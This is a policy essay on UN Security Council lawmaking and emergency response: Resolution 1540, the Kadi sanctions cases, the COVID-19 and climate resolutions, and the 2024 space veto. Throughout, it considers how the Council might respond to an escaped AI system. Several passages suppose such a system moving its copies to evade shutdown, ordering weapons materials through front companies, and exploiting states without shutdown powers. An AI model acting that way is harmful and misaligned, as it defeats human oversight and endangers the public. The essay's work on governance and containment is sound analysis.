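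According to Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the draft resolution began as an initiative to counter proliferation and ended as a more focused code of conduct that the permanent members could agree on. For example, China objected to wording that might have justified stopping ships at sea, so the United States removed it.

*Resolution 1540 (2004)* bars states from supporting non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring or possessing such weapons, and from helping or financing others to do so.

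The longest list of duties concerns materials and equipment that could go into a weapon. Governments must know where these are, keep them secure, police their borders, and control exports and goods passing through the country. They must also check who the final user is and punish violations. Governments report on these measures to the 1540 Committee, which the Council originally set up for two years.

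The permanent members could agree to these duties because they targeted non-state actors. All five are recognised nuclear powers, and the resolution did not restrict their arsenals. They already had most of the required laws, so the work fell mainly on other countries. They also kept control of the follow-up, because the Group of Experts needs the committee's approval for its proposals and any of the committee's fifteen members can block one by objecting.

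### What two decades of compliance look like

The 1540 Committee completed its latest comprehensive review in 2022. On 30 November that year, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2663, which extended the committee's mandate by ten years, to 30 November 2032. The committee is due to finish another review by December 2027.

In October 2025 the 1540 Committee (2025) counted 185 states that had submitted at least a first report and eight that had not. The other numbers, which are less impressive, come from What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing on the Council's work, and *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

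| Measure | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UN members that have filed a first report | 185 of 193 | October 2025 |
| UN members with a national contact point | 157 of 193 | March 2026 |
| Filled posts in the Group of Experts | 6 of 9 | March 2026 |
| Southeast Asian (ASEAN) members with an export control law | 6 of 11 | March 2026 |

The Southeast Asian figure is probably the best guide to how the resolution works in practice. Export controls have been a binding duty since 2004, but almost 22 years later five of the region's eleven states still had no national law on them. Several of the five had presumably filed reports with the committee. A government can file a report without having done much, because the report can cover what it plans to do as well as what it has done.

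The committee keeps detailed records, which for the 2016 review listed 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each member state. But it describes these records as an aid to implementation and does not use them to judge compliance, so there is no official list of violators. Council members say that many developing countries lack the capacity to implement the resolution and have trouble getting technical help. Outright defiance seems to be a smaller problem than the time it takes to draft laws and train customs officers.

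Disputes inside the Council slow the work further. In March 2026 the committee had no chair because members were still negotiating who would lead each committee, so the United States briefed the Council instead. The United States wants less oversight of the experts, while Russia insists that they work under the committee's strict direction. The United States has complained that one member's opposition kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

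### May the Council legislate?

The Council had taken many unusual measures before 2001, such as setting up criminal tribunals and marking borders, but Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that each was directly linked to a conflict in a particular place. Resolution 1373 was new, as Szasz (2002) pointed out in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, because the Council ordered all states to act without setting out to discipline any particular country.

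Talmon calls a resolution legislation if its duties are general and abstract, meaning that they are worded neutrally, cover an indefinite number of cases and usually have no time limit. In Resolution 1390 of January 2002, the Council ordered states to freeze the funds of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates. Resolution 1373 used almost the same words but covered anyone who commits terrorist acts, so only Resolution 1373 is legislation on Talmon's test. By the same test, a duty to regulate all AI developers would be legislation, but an order to shut down one escaped AI system would not.

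Governments hardly objected at first. When 37 states discussed how to carry out Resolution 1373 in January 2002, none complained that the Council had legislated. In April 2004, when the Council debated Resolution 1540, India's representative expressed "basic concerns" that it was increasingly making law for all states, and Egypt's denied that it had any legislative authority. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) counts nine states that raised such concerns, including Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Two of the nine, Algeria and Pakistan, had seats on the Council and still voted for the resolution.

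The objectors see the Council as something like a police force, which identifies a threat, responds, and stops when the threat is over. They think general rules belong in treaties, which bind only the states that join them. If the Council makes the rules, fifteen governments decide for everyone else, and five of the fifteen can each block any rule inconvenient to them. The judges in the Tadić case also said that the UN had no legislature in the technical sense.

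The defenders can point out that Article 39 of the Charter doesn't require a threat to be a single event or come from a single country, and that terrorism plausibly threatens the peace all the time. The open-ended list of measures in Article 41 doesn't rule out general duties either. Szasz welcomed the new practice, provided that the Council used it prudently, because treaties took too long to negotiate when problems were urgent. The British government instead denied that Resolution 1540 was legislation and described it as a cooperative way of strengthening existing treaties.

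Wang denies that the Council has a general power to legislate and considers these resolutions a misuse of its powers, but he thinks they still bind states.

The defenders seem to have the better textual argument. The complaint about who makes the rules matters more in practice, because the Council depends on the objecting governments to pass the laws, and they can delay. According to Wang, the Council learned this from Resolution 1540 and has largely stopped legislating. The main exceptions concern terrorism, including rules about people who travel abroad to fight (2014) and airline passenger data (2017).

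### Kadi and the courts

Individuals cannot sue the Security Council, but they can sue the governments that carry out its orders. The best-known case arose from related sanctions, under which states must freeze the assets of people whom a Council committee lists as linked to al-Qaida and the Taliban. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

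Kadi challenged the EU regulation. In 2005 the lower EU court said it could hardly review the regulation, because the EU had no discretion and a ruling would in effect judge the Security Council's own decision. On 3 September 2008 (*United Nations Security Council Terrorism and the Rule of Law*), the European Court of Justice disagreed and held that EU courts must test every EU measure against fundamental rights, even one that gives effect to a Security Council resolution. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to effective court review and to property. The judges annulled the regulation as it applied to him but kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

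The EU listed him again, and he won again in 2013, after the UN had taken him off its own list. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to consider requests from listed people, partly because of cases like his.

Gordon, in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy*, reads a series of European rulings as findings that some of the Council's enforcement actions are inconsistent with international law. The ruling in Kadi's case is narrower, because the judges reviewed the EU's regulation under EU law and said expressly that they were not reviewing the resolution. European governments still had to freeze his assets under international law, although an EU court had annulled the legal means of doing so.

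In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down the government order that carried out Resolution 1373's asset freeze. Ministers had frozen assets on reasonable suspicion alone, which went further than the resolution required, and had not put the measure through Parliament. Parliament restored the powers within weeks.

A company that lost its servers to a mistaken AI shutdown could bring the same kind of claim. The court would very likely rule too late to prevent the shutdown, since Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory. The judges also sided with the authorities against Kadi on one point, accepting that they need not warn someone before a first freeze because the person could move the money. The same reasoning applies to servers if a warning would let the system move its copies elsewhere. Governments should expect courts to insist on a way to challenge the shutdown afterwards,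 and possibly on compensation.

### Does Resolution 1540 already cover AI?

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. A lawful AI company does not easily fit this definition, because training a language model is not one of those activities, and a firm that handles dangerous pathogens under a government licence has lawful authority for that work. An AI company would meet the definition if it knowingly helped a customer build a biological weapon, as would any other supplier that did the same.

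An AI system fits even less well. "Entity" almost certainly means an organisation of some kind, because states have to carry out the resolution through laws that prohibit certain acts by non-state actors, and no country can prosecute a program. One could still argue that the word is wide enough to include software.

The resolution's definitions fit AI just as poorly. It defines "means of delivery" as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry these weapons, which excludes a general-purpose model that can steer such a system. "Related materials" include technology, but only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini concludes that the resolution does not account for AI technologies that are intangible and have both civilian and military uses.

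Even so, Resolution 1540 offers some protection against an uncontrolled AI system that tried to obtain a weapon. Locking up pathogens in laboratories and checking exporters' customers make theft and fraud harder for people and AI systems alike. UNODA describes how the logistics company DHL screens shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists. An order that an AI system placed through a front company would have to pass the same checks. Officials know that these controls cover physical goods much better than software. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, Japanese and Philippine participants discussed how AI, semiconductors and biotechnology cross borders in both tangible and intangible forms.

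### Proposals for an AI resolution

In *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, Cleobury (2023) thinks that a comprehensive binding agreement on military AI is unlikely and that any new treaty will take time. He proposes that, in the meantime, the main states using AI declare, alone or jointly, that humans will remain responsible for decision-making, and that the Security Council then endorse these declarations in a resolution. He calls the declarations "negative AI assurances", a name that recalls nuclear powers' promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. The plan addresses governments' own use of AI, so it would place no duties on private developers.

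Other writers use Resolution 1540 mainly as a source of lessons. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* applies lessons from the resolution's coordination, capacity building and risk assessment to international norms in cyberspace. Nicolini is concerned with AI-enabled weapons, and much of that concern is about people misusing AI while still in control of it.

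It is hard to find a published draft that would oblige every state to regulate its AI developers as Resolution 1540 obliges them to regulate dangerous materials, but it isn't difficult to sketch one. States would have to make it a crime to release a system deliberately designed to escape human control. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and keep a tested way of shutting them down. Cloud companies would have to know who rents large amounts of computing, and a national authority would need the legal power to cut a customer off at once. Each government would name a contact point and report to a committee.

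The permanent members would find a similar resolution on AI harder to accept than Resolution 1540. The 2004 resolution mostly burdened other countries, but one on AI would first burden companies in the United States and China. It would also be harder to draft, because no treaty defines which AI models are dangerous, whereas Resolution 1540 could build on treaties about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The drafters could leave "dangerous" undefined, as the Council did with "terrorism" in 2001, but some governments would then probably use the resolution against software they disliked for other reasons.

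The Council's recent record on new weapons technology is also poor. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution on keeping nuclear weapons out of outer space, a veto that Wang discusses. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. A rival Russian draft failed the following month. The American government had been accusing Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, so Russia had reason to see the first draft as aimed at itself. The United States or China could easily see an AI resolution the same way.

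### Before an emergency and during one

If the permanent members agreed, the most useful result would be national laws. A resolution could require every country to create an emergency power to disconnect servers, which many may now lack. The contact points would also help. Resolution 1540 has 157 of them, so a government that discovers a smuggling attempt can usually find the responsible official in another country without going through an embassy. An AI emergency would leave much less time to search for the right official.

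The Council would have to start years before the rules were needed, and the countries with the weakest administrations would probably be the last to comply. An uncontrolled AI system could exploit their delay, because it needs only a few places where nobody has the power to switch it off. Rules that covered the dozen or so countries with most of the world's computing capacity would provide much of the protection, and most of those countries are rich enough to implement them quickly.

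Resolutions like these would be almost no use for directing the response once a system had escaped. States had 90 days to report under Resolution 1373 and six months under Resolution 1540. The 1540 Committee can't order anyone to act, and a single member can hold up its experts. General duties also leave each government to decide how and when to use its powers. If a host state had the power to shut down a data centre but chose not to, the Council would need to issue a separate order for that case.

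Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, and governments that had argued over terrorism for years accepted sweeping duties. This suggests that the Council might legislate on AI after a serious incident that frightened all five permanent members. States would then write their laws after that incident, in preparation for the next one.

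## The COVID-19 pandemic and how fast the Council acts

The Council adopted its first resolution on COVID-19 on 1 July 2020, 112 days after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, compared with 17 days for Resolution 1373. Just over 4,000 people had died when WHO made its declaration on 11 March. By the Council's vote, the virus had killed more than half a million, according to UN News' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN's global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020). A dispute between the United States and China over whether to mention WHO caused most of the delay. The resolution put no health duties on any government.

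### From the first draft to the vote

UN headquarters in New York closed to all but essential services on 16 March, and the Council spent about two weeks arranging to meet by video. That explains some of the early delay. But the General Assembly worked under the same conditions and adopted a resolution on the pandemic on 2 April with 188 co-sponsors, according to Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security* (2020).

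Estonia made the first attempt in the Council on 18 March, when it proposed a press statement. China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic had anything to do with international peace and security. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, the Council's president that month, argued at a press conference that COVID-19 was not on the Council's agenda, according to Kujenga Amani, a website on peacebuilding in Africa. At about the same time, France began talks among the five permanent members, but these soon stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China.

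On 23 March the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a global ceasefire so that countries at war could fight the virus. The Council was more used to supporting ceasefires than to dealing with public health. Tunisia circulated among the ten elected members a draft that backed the appeal, but they disagreed about sanctions. South Africa wanted the Council to encourage states to ease them during the pandemic, while the European members expected the United States to reject this.

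The Council did not meet about the pandemic until 9 April. Guterres told members in that closed session that the pandemic posed "a significant threat to the maintenance of international peace and security". He listed eight dangers, including postponed elections, stalled peace talks and a higher risk of bioterrorism. Members agreed on a short statement to the press supporting his efforts.

Five days later President Trump halted American funding for WHO, which he accused of mishandling the outbreak. France and Tunisia merged their drafts and presented the result on 23 April, but by then the United States would not accept any mention of WHO and China insisted on one. China also opposed the American request for a reference to "transparency". The United States offered to drop that request and all its other changes if the draft did not mention WHO. Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution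 on COVID-19* (2020) gives the fullest account of the bargaining.

On 7 May France and Tunisia proposed a compromise that mentioned only "specialized health agencies". NBC New York reported that diplomats believed the United States and China had accepted it, but the United States rejected it on 8 May. An American official said that the Council should either limit itself to the ceasefire or address transparency and accountability properly (DW's *US blocks UN vote on coronavirus pandemic* (2020)). Estonia and Germany then offered a shorter text on the ceasefire alone, but it got little support. Several members, including Russia, Indonesia and Vietnam, thought that leaving out WHO would send a bad signal.

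The solution came in late June. The Council would say it had "considered" the General Assembly's resolution of 2 April, which acknowledges WHO's crucial role. This allowed China to point to the reference and the United States to say that the Council's own text did not name the agency. The compromise required no new facts or text, since the Assembly's resolution was already 36 days old when the United States blocked the May draft.

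France and Tunisia could also have put their draft to a vote in May and made the United States choose between accepting it and casting a public veto. They kept negotiating, which took another 54 days but produced a unanimous vote.

### A ceasefire and a weaker finding

The Council's main demand in Resolution 2532 was "a general and immediate cessation of hostilities in all situations on its agenda". It also called on all parties to armed conflicts to observe a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days so that aid could get through. Both provisions exempted military operations against ISIL, al-Qaida and other groups the Council had designated as terrorist. This exemption helped persuade Russia and the United States to accept a global ceasefire.

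Resolution 2532 contained few health measures. The Council asked the Secretary-General to speed up the UN's own response and to have peacekeepers help host governments contain the virus. It did not ask states to share data, keep borders open or follow WHO's advice, although it had urged them to follow that advice during the Ebola outbreak. Negri adds in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532* that the Council did not threaten sanctions against anyone who kept fighting.

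In the preamble, the Council considered the pandemic "likely to endanger" the maintenance of international peace and security. In 2014 it had determined that Ebola "constitutes a threat". A lower death toll cannot explain the weaker wording, because COVID-19 had caused roughly 200 times as many recorded deaths by the 2020 vote as Ebola had by the 2014 vote.

Lawyers noticed that the phrase "likely to endanger" in the resolution's preamble comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Negri reports two explanations from the literature: the Council may have needed the phrase to reach consensus, or it may have deliberately chosen a preventive approach. She also points out that the ceasefire demand looks like a provisional measure under Article 40, which is in Chapter VII. The Council did not say which chapter it was using.

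Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, thinks the two findings differ less than they seem to. Article 39 uses the phrase "threat to the peace", whereas the Ebola resolution uses "threat to international peace and security". Pobjie argues that this longer phrase means the same as "likely to endanger", the wording in the COVID-19 resolution, and that neither resolution contains a finding under Article 39. On this view, both rest on the Council's general responsibility under Article 24.

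This is probably too strict about the Ebola resolution. As Pobjie acknowledges, the Council used the longer phrase for Somalia, Rwanda and Haiti and still took measures under Chapter VII. A government could therefore cite the Ebola wording as a basis for binding measures, but would struggle to cite the COVID-19 wording that way.

Pobjie tentatively suggests that the Council chose the weaker phrase because governments may resist it less than a finding under Article 39, which opens the way to sanctions and force. She cites the Council's reluctance in 1946 to call Franco's Spain a threat to the peace, which probably had the same cause. She also suggests that the narrow focus on armed conflict may have been all the permanent members could agree on while they quarrelled over the pandemic. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, but both fit the drafting history. China had doubted from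 the start that the subject belonged in the Council, and the United States had wanted a text that blamed China. A stronger finding would have made that blame more serious.

The Council's choice of words would greatly affect what it could order in response to an uncontrolled AI system. Pobjie argues that the Council can make binding decisions under Article 24 without a finding under Article 39, but that these decisions cannot include the enforcement measures in Articles 41 and 42. If that is right, a finding that an AI system was "likely to endanger" peace might support an order to preserve logs or share technical information. It would probably not support an order to cut network connections in a country that objected, because that would be an Article 41 measure.

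### What became of the ceasefire

After Guterres's appeal, armed groups in several countries committed to ceasefires, and by late June 171 UN members and observers had endorsed a statement of support. But ten Hove (2020) reported in May, in *COVID-19*, that momentum was vanishing, and according to Webb (2020), in *Security Council Fails on Global Ceasefire*, the appeal had met with "limited success" by June. Some Council members were by then asking what a resolution could still add.

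The resolution added little. Within a week of the vote, the ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group, cited it and offered a 90-day truce, which Colombia's government refused. War broke out between Armenia and Azerbaijan on 27 September, when a 90-day pause starting on the day of the vote would still have been in force. Another war began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November. Nobody knows how many groups would have kept their promises if the Council had backed the appeal in March, when the idea was new, but doing so was surely the Council's best chance to have some effect.

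### Eight days for vaccines

The Council returned to the pandemic in February 2021, and this time it acted quickly. The United Kingdom circulated a draft on vaccines on 18 February, and the Council unanimously adopted it as Resolution 2565 on 26 February. The Council demanded humanitarian pauses so that health workers could vaccinate people in war zones. It also called for support for COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines between rich and poor countries, and invited countries that were able to donate doses to do so.

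The draft mentioned WHO several times and praised its "crucial role" (Security Council Report, *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021). President Biden had reversed the American withdrawal from the agency on his first day in office in January. Sanctions caused less argument than in 2020, though the United States and European members still objected at first to a paragraph that Russia wanted. China repeatedly asked for more time.

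The disease and the voting procedure were the same as in 2020, and the main change was in the American position on WHO. The comparison isn't perfect, because the British draft had a narrower aim and could build on Resolution 2532. Still, the British draft took eight days to pass, while Resolution 2532 took 105 days from Estonia's first proposal.

The Council's speed seems to have made less difference to compliance. The Council said it would review particular cases where fighting blocked vaccination and consider further measures. In December 2021 its members were due to discuss in closed consultations how both resolutions were being carried out (Security Council Report's *Consultations on the Implementation of Resolutions 2532 and 2565 on COVID-19* (2021)).

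### Five emergencies compared

| Emergency | Triggering event | First resolution | Days between | What the Council ordered or asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | North Korea invades the South, 25 June 1950 | Resolution 82, 25 June 1950 | 0 | An end to the fighting and a North Korean withdrawal |
| Kuwait | Iraq invades, 2 August 1990 | Resolution 660, 2 August 1990 | 0 | Immediate and unconditional Iraqi withdrawal |
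| Attacks on the United States | 11 September 2001 | Resolution 1368, 12 September 2001 | 1 | Cooperation to bring those responsible to justice |
| Ebola | WHO declares an international emergency, 8 August 2014 | Resolution 2177, 18 September 2014 | 41 | Open borders, medical help and supplies (no orders) |
| COVID-19 | WHO declares an international emergency, 30 January 2020 | Resolution 2532, 1 July 2020 | 153 (112 from the pandemic declaration) | A ceasefire and a 90-day humanitarian pause |

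The day counts use local dates. The invasion of South Korea began when it was the afternoon of 24 June in New York, so the Council actually took about a day to act. The choice of starting point matters much more for the diseases, which spread for months before anyone declared an emergency. Counting from Guinea's first report to WHO would raise the Ebola figure to 179 days.

A quick first resolution may also do very little. Resolution 1368 imposed no binding duties, and those came 16 days later in Resolution 1373. Iraq ignored Resolution 660. The Council imposed economic sanctions on it four days after the invasion but did not authorise force until 29 November, 119 days after the invasion. In Korea, by contrast, the Council recommended military help for the South within two days. It never took enforcement action over Ebola or COVID-19.

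### Calling a meeting and circulating a draft

The Council's rules do little to prevent it from acting on the day of an emergency. *Chapter I* of its rules of procedure requires the president to call a meeting if any Council member asks for one, if a state brings a dispute or situation to the Council under Article 35 of the UN Charter, or if the Secretary-General raises a matter under Article 99 of the Charter. Members normally receive the agenda three days ahead, but in urgent cases it can arrive with the notice of the meeting.

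The Charter obliges every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so nobody has to travel for a meeting. The *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), which sets out the current working methods, repeats that the Council must be able to meet "at any time and at short notice". It also lets the country that asked for an emergency meeting speak first to explain why.

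Drafting usually takes longer than calling the meeting. One member, known as the penholder, writes a text and discusses it with the others. The Council's guidance encourages but does not require at least one round of talks with all fifteen members. The penholder then usually sets a deadline for objections, a step diplomats call a silence procedure. If nobody objects, the text is agreed, but any member can ask for more time or "break silence" and reopen the talks. The version ready for a vote goes out "in blue", a term that comes from the colour of the print.

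In a normal meeting, voting takes a minute or two. During the pandemic, members voted in writing and had 24 hours to reply, which added about a day to the 112 days.

No rule sets when an ambassador must consult the capital. In practice, most ambassadors need instructions before they vote on anything important, and they ask again if the text changes. China asked for extra time more than once in February 2021, partly because the British draft had changed late and the Chinese delegation wanted further instructions. If it is the middle of the night in one capital, a meeting may have to wait until a minister there is awake.

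The Council can vote even if an elected member's ambassador is still waiting for instructions from their government. Yemen's ambassador had none on the morning Iraq invaded Kuwait and did not take part, and Resolution 660 passed with 14 votes. Egypt and India did not take part in the vote on military help for South Korea for the same reason. Voting before a permanent member's ambassador has instructions would be much riskier, because the ambassador might veto the text simply because nobody in its government had read it.

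### Why some emergencies take a day and others months

The Council voted within hours of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 under the same rules, so procedure alone cannot explain the delay in 2020. Perhaps the Council acts quickly whenever the permanent members agree on the facts and on who is responsible. Kuwait fits that explanation best, because everyone could see Iraq's army there and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union defended the invasion.

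Korea fits less well, because the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should occupy China's seat and would very likely have vetoed the resolution had it attended. In September 2001 the Council did not name a culprit. No permanent member expected the resolution to blame it or its allies, and that may matter more than agreement on who was responsible. It would also explain why the Council acted far faster on Ebola, for which nobody blamed a permanent member, than on COVID-19.

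*The UN Security Council's Response to COVID-19* explains the weak response differently, arguing that it was predictable because the Council is hesitant and ill-equipped to deal with unconventional threats, even where it has precedents. The Ebola resolution lends this some support, since it took 41 days even though it was uncontroversial. But International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, described pandemics as an area that had often seemed among the most promising for the Council outside its traditional work. The eight days in February 2021 also suggest that members could act fairly quickly on a health emergency once their main dispute was over.

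Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since the three fast ones are famous partly because the Council acted. Bringing a draft resolution to a vote quickly also doesn't make it more likely to pass. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the facts were at least as clear as in Kuwait, and the Council voted the next day, but Russia vetoed the draft.

A fast vote can also be poorly informed. On 11 March 2004, the day that bombs killed almost 200 people on trains in Madrid, the Council unanimously condemned the attack and attributed it to the Basque group ETA, as Spain's government wanted, but Islamist militants had carried it out. The Council could easily make the same error in the first hours of an AI emergency. A resolution that described the damage and ordered help with containment, without attributing responsibility, would be safer and easier to agree on.

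An AI emergency would share some of the features that slowed the Council in 2020. Rivalry over AI would give the United States and China reason to distrust each other's accounts of what had happened. If the developer's government asked for help and the draft resolution avoided blame, a vote within a day or two seems possible. If that government disputed where the system came from or which experts should investigate, negotiations could last for weeks. Even one day might be too long, and members could most easily save time by negotiating most of a text before an emergency began.

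## The vetoed climate resolution of 2021

Negotiating a text before an emergency saves time only if the permanent members will accept it. Ireland and Niger spent the autumn of 2021 on a draft resolution that would have made climate change part of the Council's regular work on conflict. Russia vetoed it on 13 December, although the draft ordered no sanctions and 113 states had co-sponsored it.

### What Ireland and Niger proposed

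The Council had debated climate and security since 2007 without agreeing on a general resolution on the subject. In 2020 Germany and nine other members drafted one but never put it to a vote, because China, Russia and the United States strongly resisted it, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). By autumn 2021 the United States, under a new president, supported the idea. Ireland and Niger apparently based their draft on the German one.

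Most of the 17 numbered paragraphs in the draft (UN Security Council, 2021) concern the UN's own staff. The draft asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies and to report within two years on how climate change affected security in countries and regions already on the Council's agenda. It also encouraged peacekeeping missions to add climate specialists, as the mission in Somalia had done, and asked for staff training paid for from existing budgets. Only the last paragraph opens with "decides", and it just keeps the subject on the Council's agenda.

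The preamble says that the effects of climate change can contribute to future conflicts and pose "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". This wording is weaker than that of the Ebola resolution, in which the Council determined that the outbreak was a threat. The United Nations press summary *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII when it voted. This looks like a mistake, because neither the draft nor the meeting record mentions Chapter VII.

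At a negotiating session on 11 October, twelve members asked for only minor changes. China, India and Russia doubted that the Council should deal with the subject at all, and Russia said it would not discuss the text further. When Ireland and Niger put a draft under the silence procedure on 29 November, the same three governments objected in nearly identical letters. The sponsors then dropped a request that the Secretary-General consider appointing a special representative for climate security, but seem to have made no other important concession.

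The Council voted 12 to 2, with Russia and India against and China abstaining. The draft had enough votes to pass, so only Russia's veto defeated it. After the vote, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, asked about the 80 countries that had not co-sponsored the draft. But some of those countries supported it. France, Kenya and Vietnam voted for it, and some governments tried to add their names as co-sponsors after the deadline (Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021)).

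### The objections and the replies

In the record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), Russia, India and China give overlapping reasons for not supporting the resolution. These concern the Council's expertise, the mandates of other UN bodies, and what the Council might do after calling climate change a security matter.

On expertise, Nebenzia said the draft would have peacekeepers judge the effects of climate change after a short training course, and that their conclusions would be dubious. He wanted to leave the research to climate and weather experts. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accepted that climate change could affect peace but thought that how it leads to conflict was "far from clear", and that droughts, food shortages and unfairly shared resources were more direct causes. In a debate earlier that year, China's representative had also said the Council lacked the specialised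 tools and knowledge (United Nations). Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, replied that the evidence was compelling and that the Council needed a way to collect and consider it. Her reply seems right for this draft, because if the link between climate and conflict is poorly understood, that is a reason to ask for a report on it.

The argument about mandates was that governments already negotiated on climate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which includes nearly every country and decides by consensus. India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, said that moving the subject to the Council would let a few states decide without most developing countries, even though several of those states had done the most to cause the problem. Ireland and Niger had tried to address this concern by calling the convention and the Paris Agreement the primary forums for negotiating the global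 response in their draft. Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, also asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 when WHO existed, and none of the three answered him in the meeting.

Russia objected most sharply to the possibility of intervention. Nebenzia called the draft a "ticking time bomb" that would let the Council put almost any country on its agenda, because climate change affects the whole world. Two weeks earlier, his deputy, Dmitry Polyanskiy, had told reporters that bringing climate to the Council and trying to use Chapter VII "might be very dangerous". Byrne Nason answered that the draft dealt only with climate risks in conflicts already on the Council's agenda.

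The text mostly supports her. Russia also couldn't have used its veto to keep a country off the agenda, since that vote is procedural. But Russia was also worried about later resolutions, and this concern was better founded. The preamble refers to a risk to global peace without limiting it to existing conflicts, and a future sponsor could have cited those words to support something stronger.

All three objections could return in a debate on AI. The objection about mandates would be weaker than it was for climate, because no AI treaty has the nearly universal membership of the climate convention. Russia has still argued that AI, too, belongs in other forums. The objection about expertise would be stronger, since much of the relevant knowledge is inside a few companies. The fear of intervention would depend on the resolution's wording. A government that hosts data centres could reasonably worry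 about a resolution that called advanced AI in general a threat to peace, but it would have less to fear from one about a particular system that had already escaped.

### Why Ebola passed and climate did not

The two texts had similar support outside the Council. Crisis Group ranks the climate draft's 113 co-sponsors second in the Council's history, behind the Ebola resolution's 134. Neither text ordered states to act. The Ebola resolution, if anything, asked more of governments, because it called on them to lift border restrictions, while the climate draft mainly asked UN officials for analysis.

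The climate draft's scope is probably the main reason for the different result. Russia and China had let the Council mention climate in resolutions on particular places, including one on the Lake Chad Basin in 2017, and China said it wanted to continue that way. Shortly before the vote, Russia, with China and India, offered a draft on the Sahel that included climate among the region's problems. Crisis Group suspects that this draft was meant to placate Niger or to serve as a distraction. Even so, it fits poorly with the view that the Council should not deal with climate at all, and better with a dislike of a rule that would apply everywhere and have no end date.

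The climate draft also didn't respond to a single crisis. In 2014 three presidents asked for help with an Ebola outbreak in their own countries, and governments that voted for the resolution could expect it to matter less once the outbreak ended. Niger was badly affected by climate change and its president called for the 2021 resolution in person, but nobody could say when the problem would be over. A government that voted for the climate draft was therefore agreeing to let the Council raise the subject indefinitely.

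Economic interests mattered too. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said after the veto that climate "cannot be a factor that limits the right of countries to develop", as The Moscow Times (2021) reported. Russia earns much of its income from oil and gas. India, which depends heavily on coal, said that rich countries owed poorer ones $1 trillion in climate finance and were using the Council to distract from their failure to pay. Kenya voted for the draft but similarly complained that some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed weaker commitments at the Glasgow climate summit a month before. The draft did not limit emissions or specify who should pay, so its opponents were again objecting to what might come later.

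The sponsors' tactics may have contributed to the veto. France feared that a veto would set back the Council's work on climate and urged Ireland to avoid a showdown, while the United States seems to have favoured a tougher line towards Russia. Russia objected to the whole idea, so further talks would probably have achieved little unless the sponsors had limited the text to the Sahel. Pressure apparently did work on China, which abstained despite having formally objected. According to Crisis Group, other members had warned China that voting against the resolution would hurt its image as a leader on climate.

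The researchers Krampe and de Coning expected the veto to delay a general resolution by another year or two, but the delay has been longer. At a 2025 meeting, members were still exchanging examples of how climate change worsens conflict (United Nations).

A resolution about one escaped AI system would resemble the Ebola resolution, while one declaring advanced AI in general a security risk would resemble the climate draft. The general resolution would be more useful for preparation but much more likely to fail, because the United States and China would expect it to lead to limits on an industry that is very important to both.

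### Nuclear weapons in space, April 2024

A later draft resolution from the United States and Japan is a closer parallel than the climate resolution to an AI case in which other governments suspect a permanent member's own technology. It followed an American accusation in February 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for attacking satellites, which President Putin called unfounded. In the 2021 climate case, nobody accused Russia of causing a particular emergency.

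The 2024 draft resolution on weapons in outer space affirmed the duty under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and called on states not to develop such weapons specifically to put them there. These demands would have required little of a government with no such programme, and 65 states co-sponsored the text. The sponsors circulated it on 14 March and revised it several times. China and Russia objected under the silence procedure on 11 April (Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024)).

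Russia and China proposed an amendment asking states to keep weapons of every kind, not only nuclear ones, out of space and to negotiate a binding treaty. The Council voted on the amendment first, and it failed with seven votes for, seven against and Switzerland abstaining. Russia then vetoed the unamended draft on 24 April and was the only member to vote against it.

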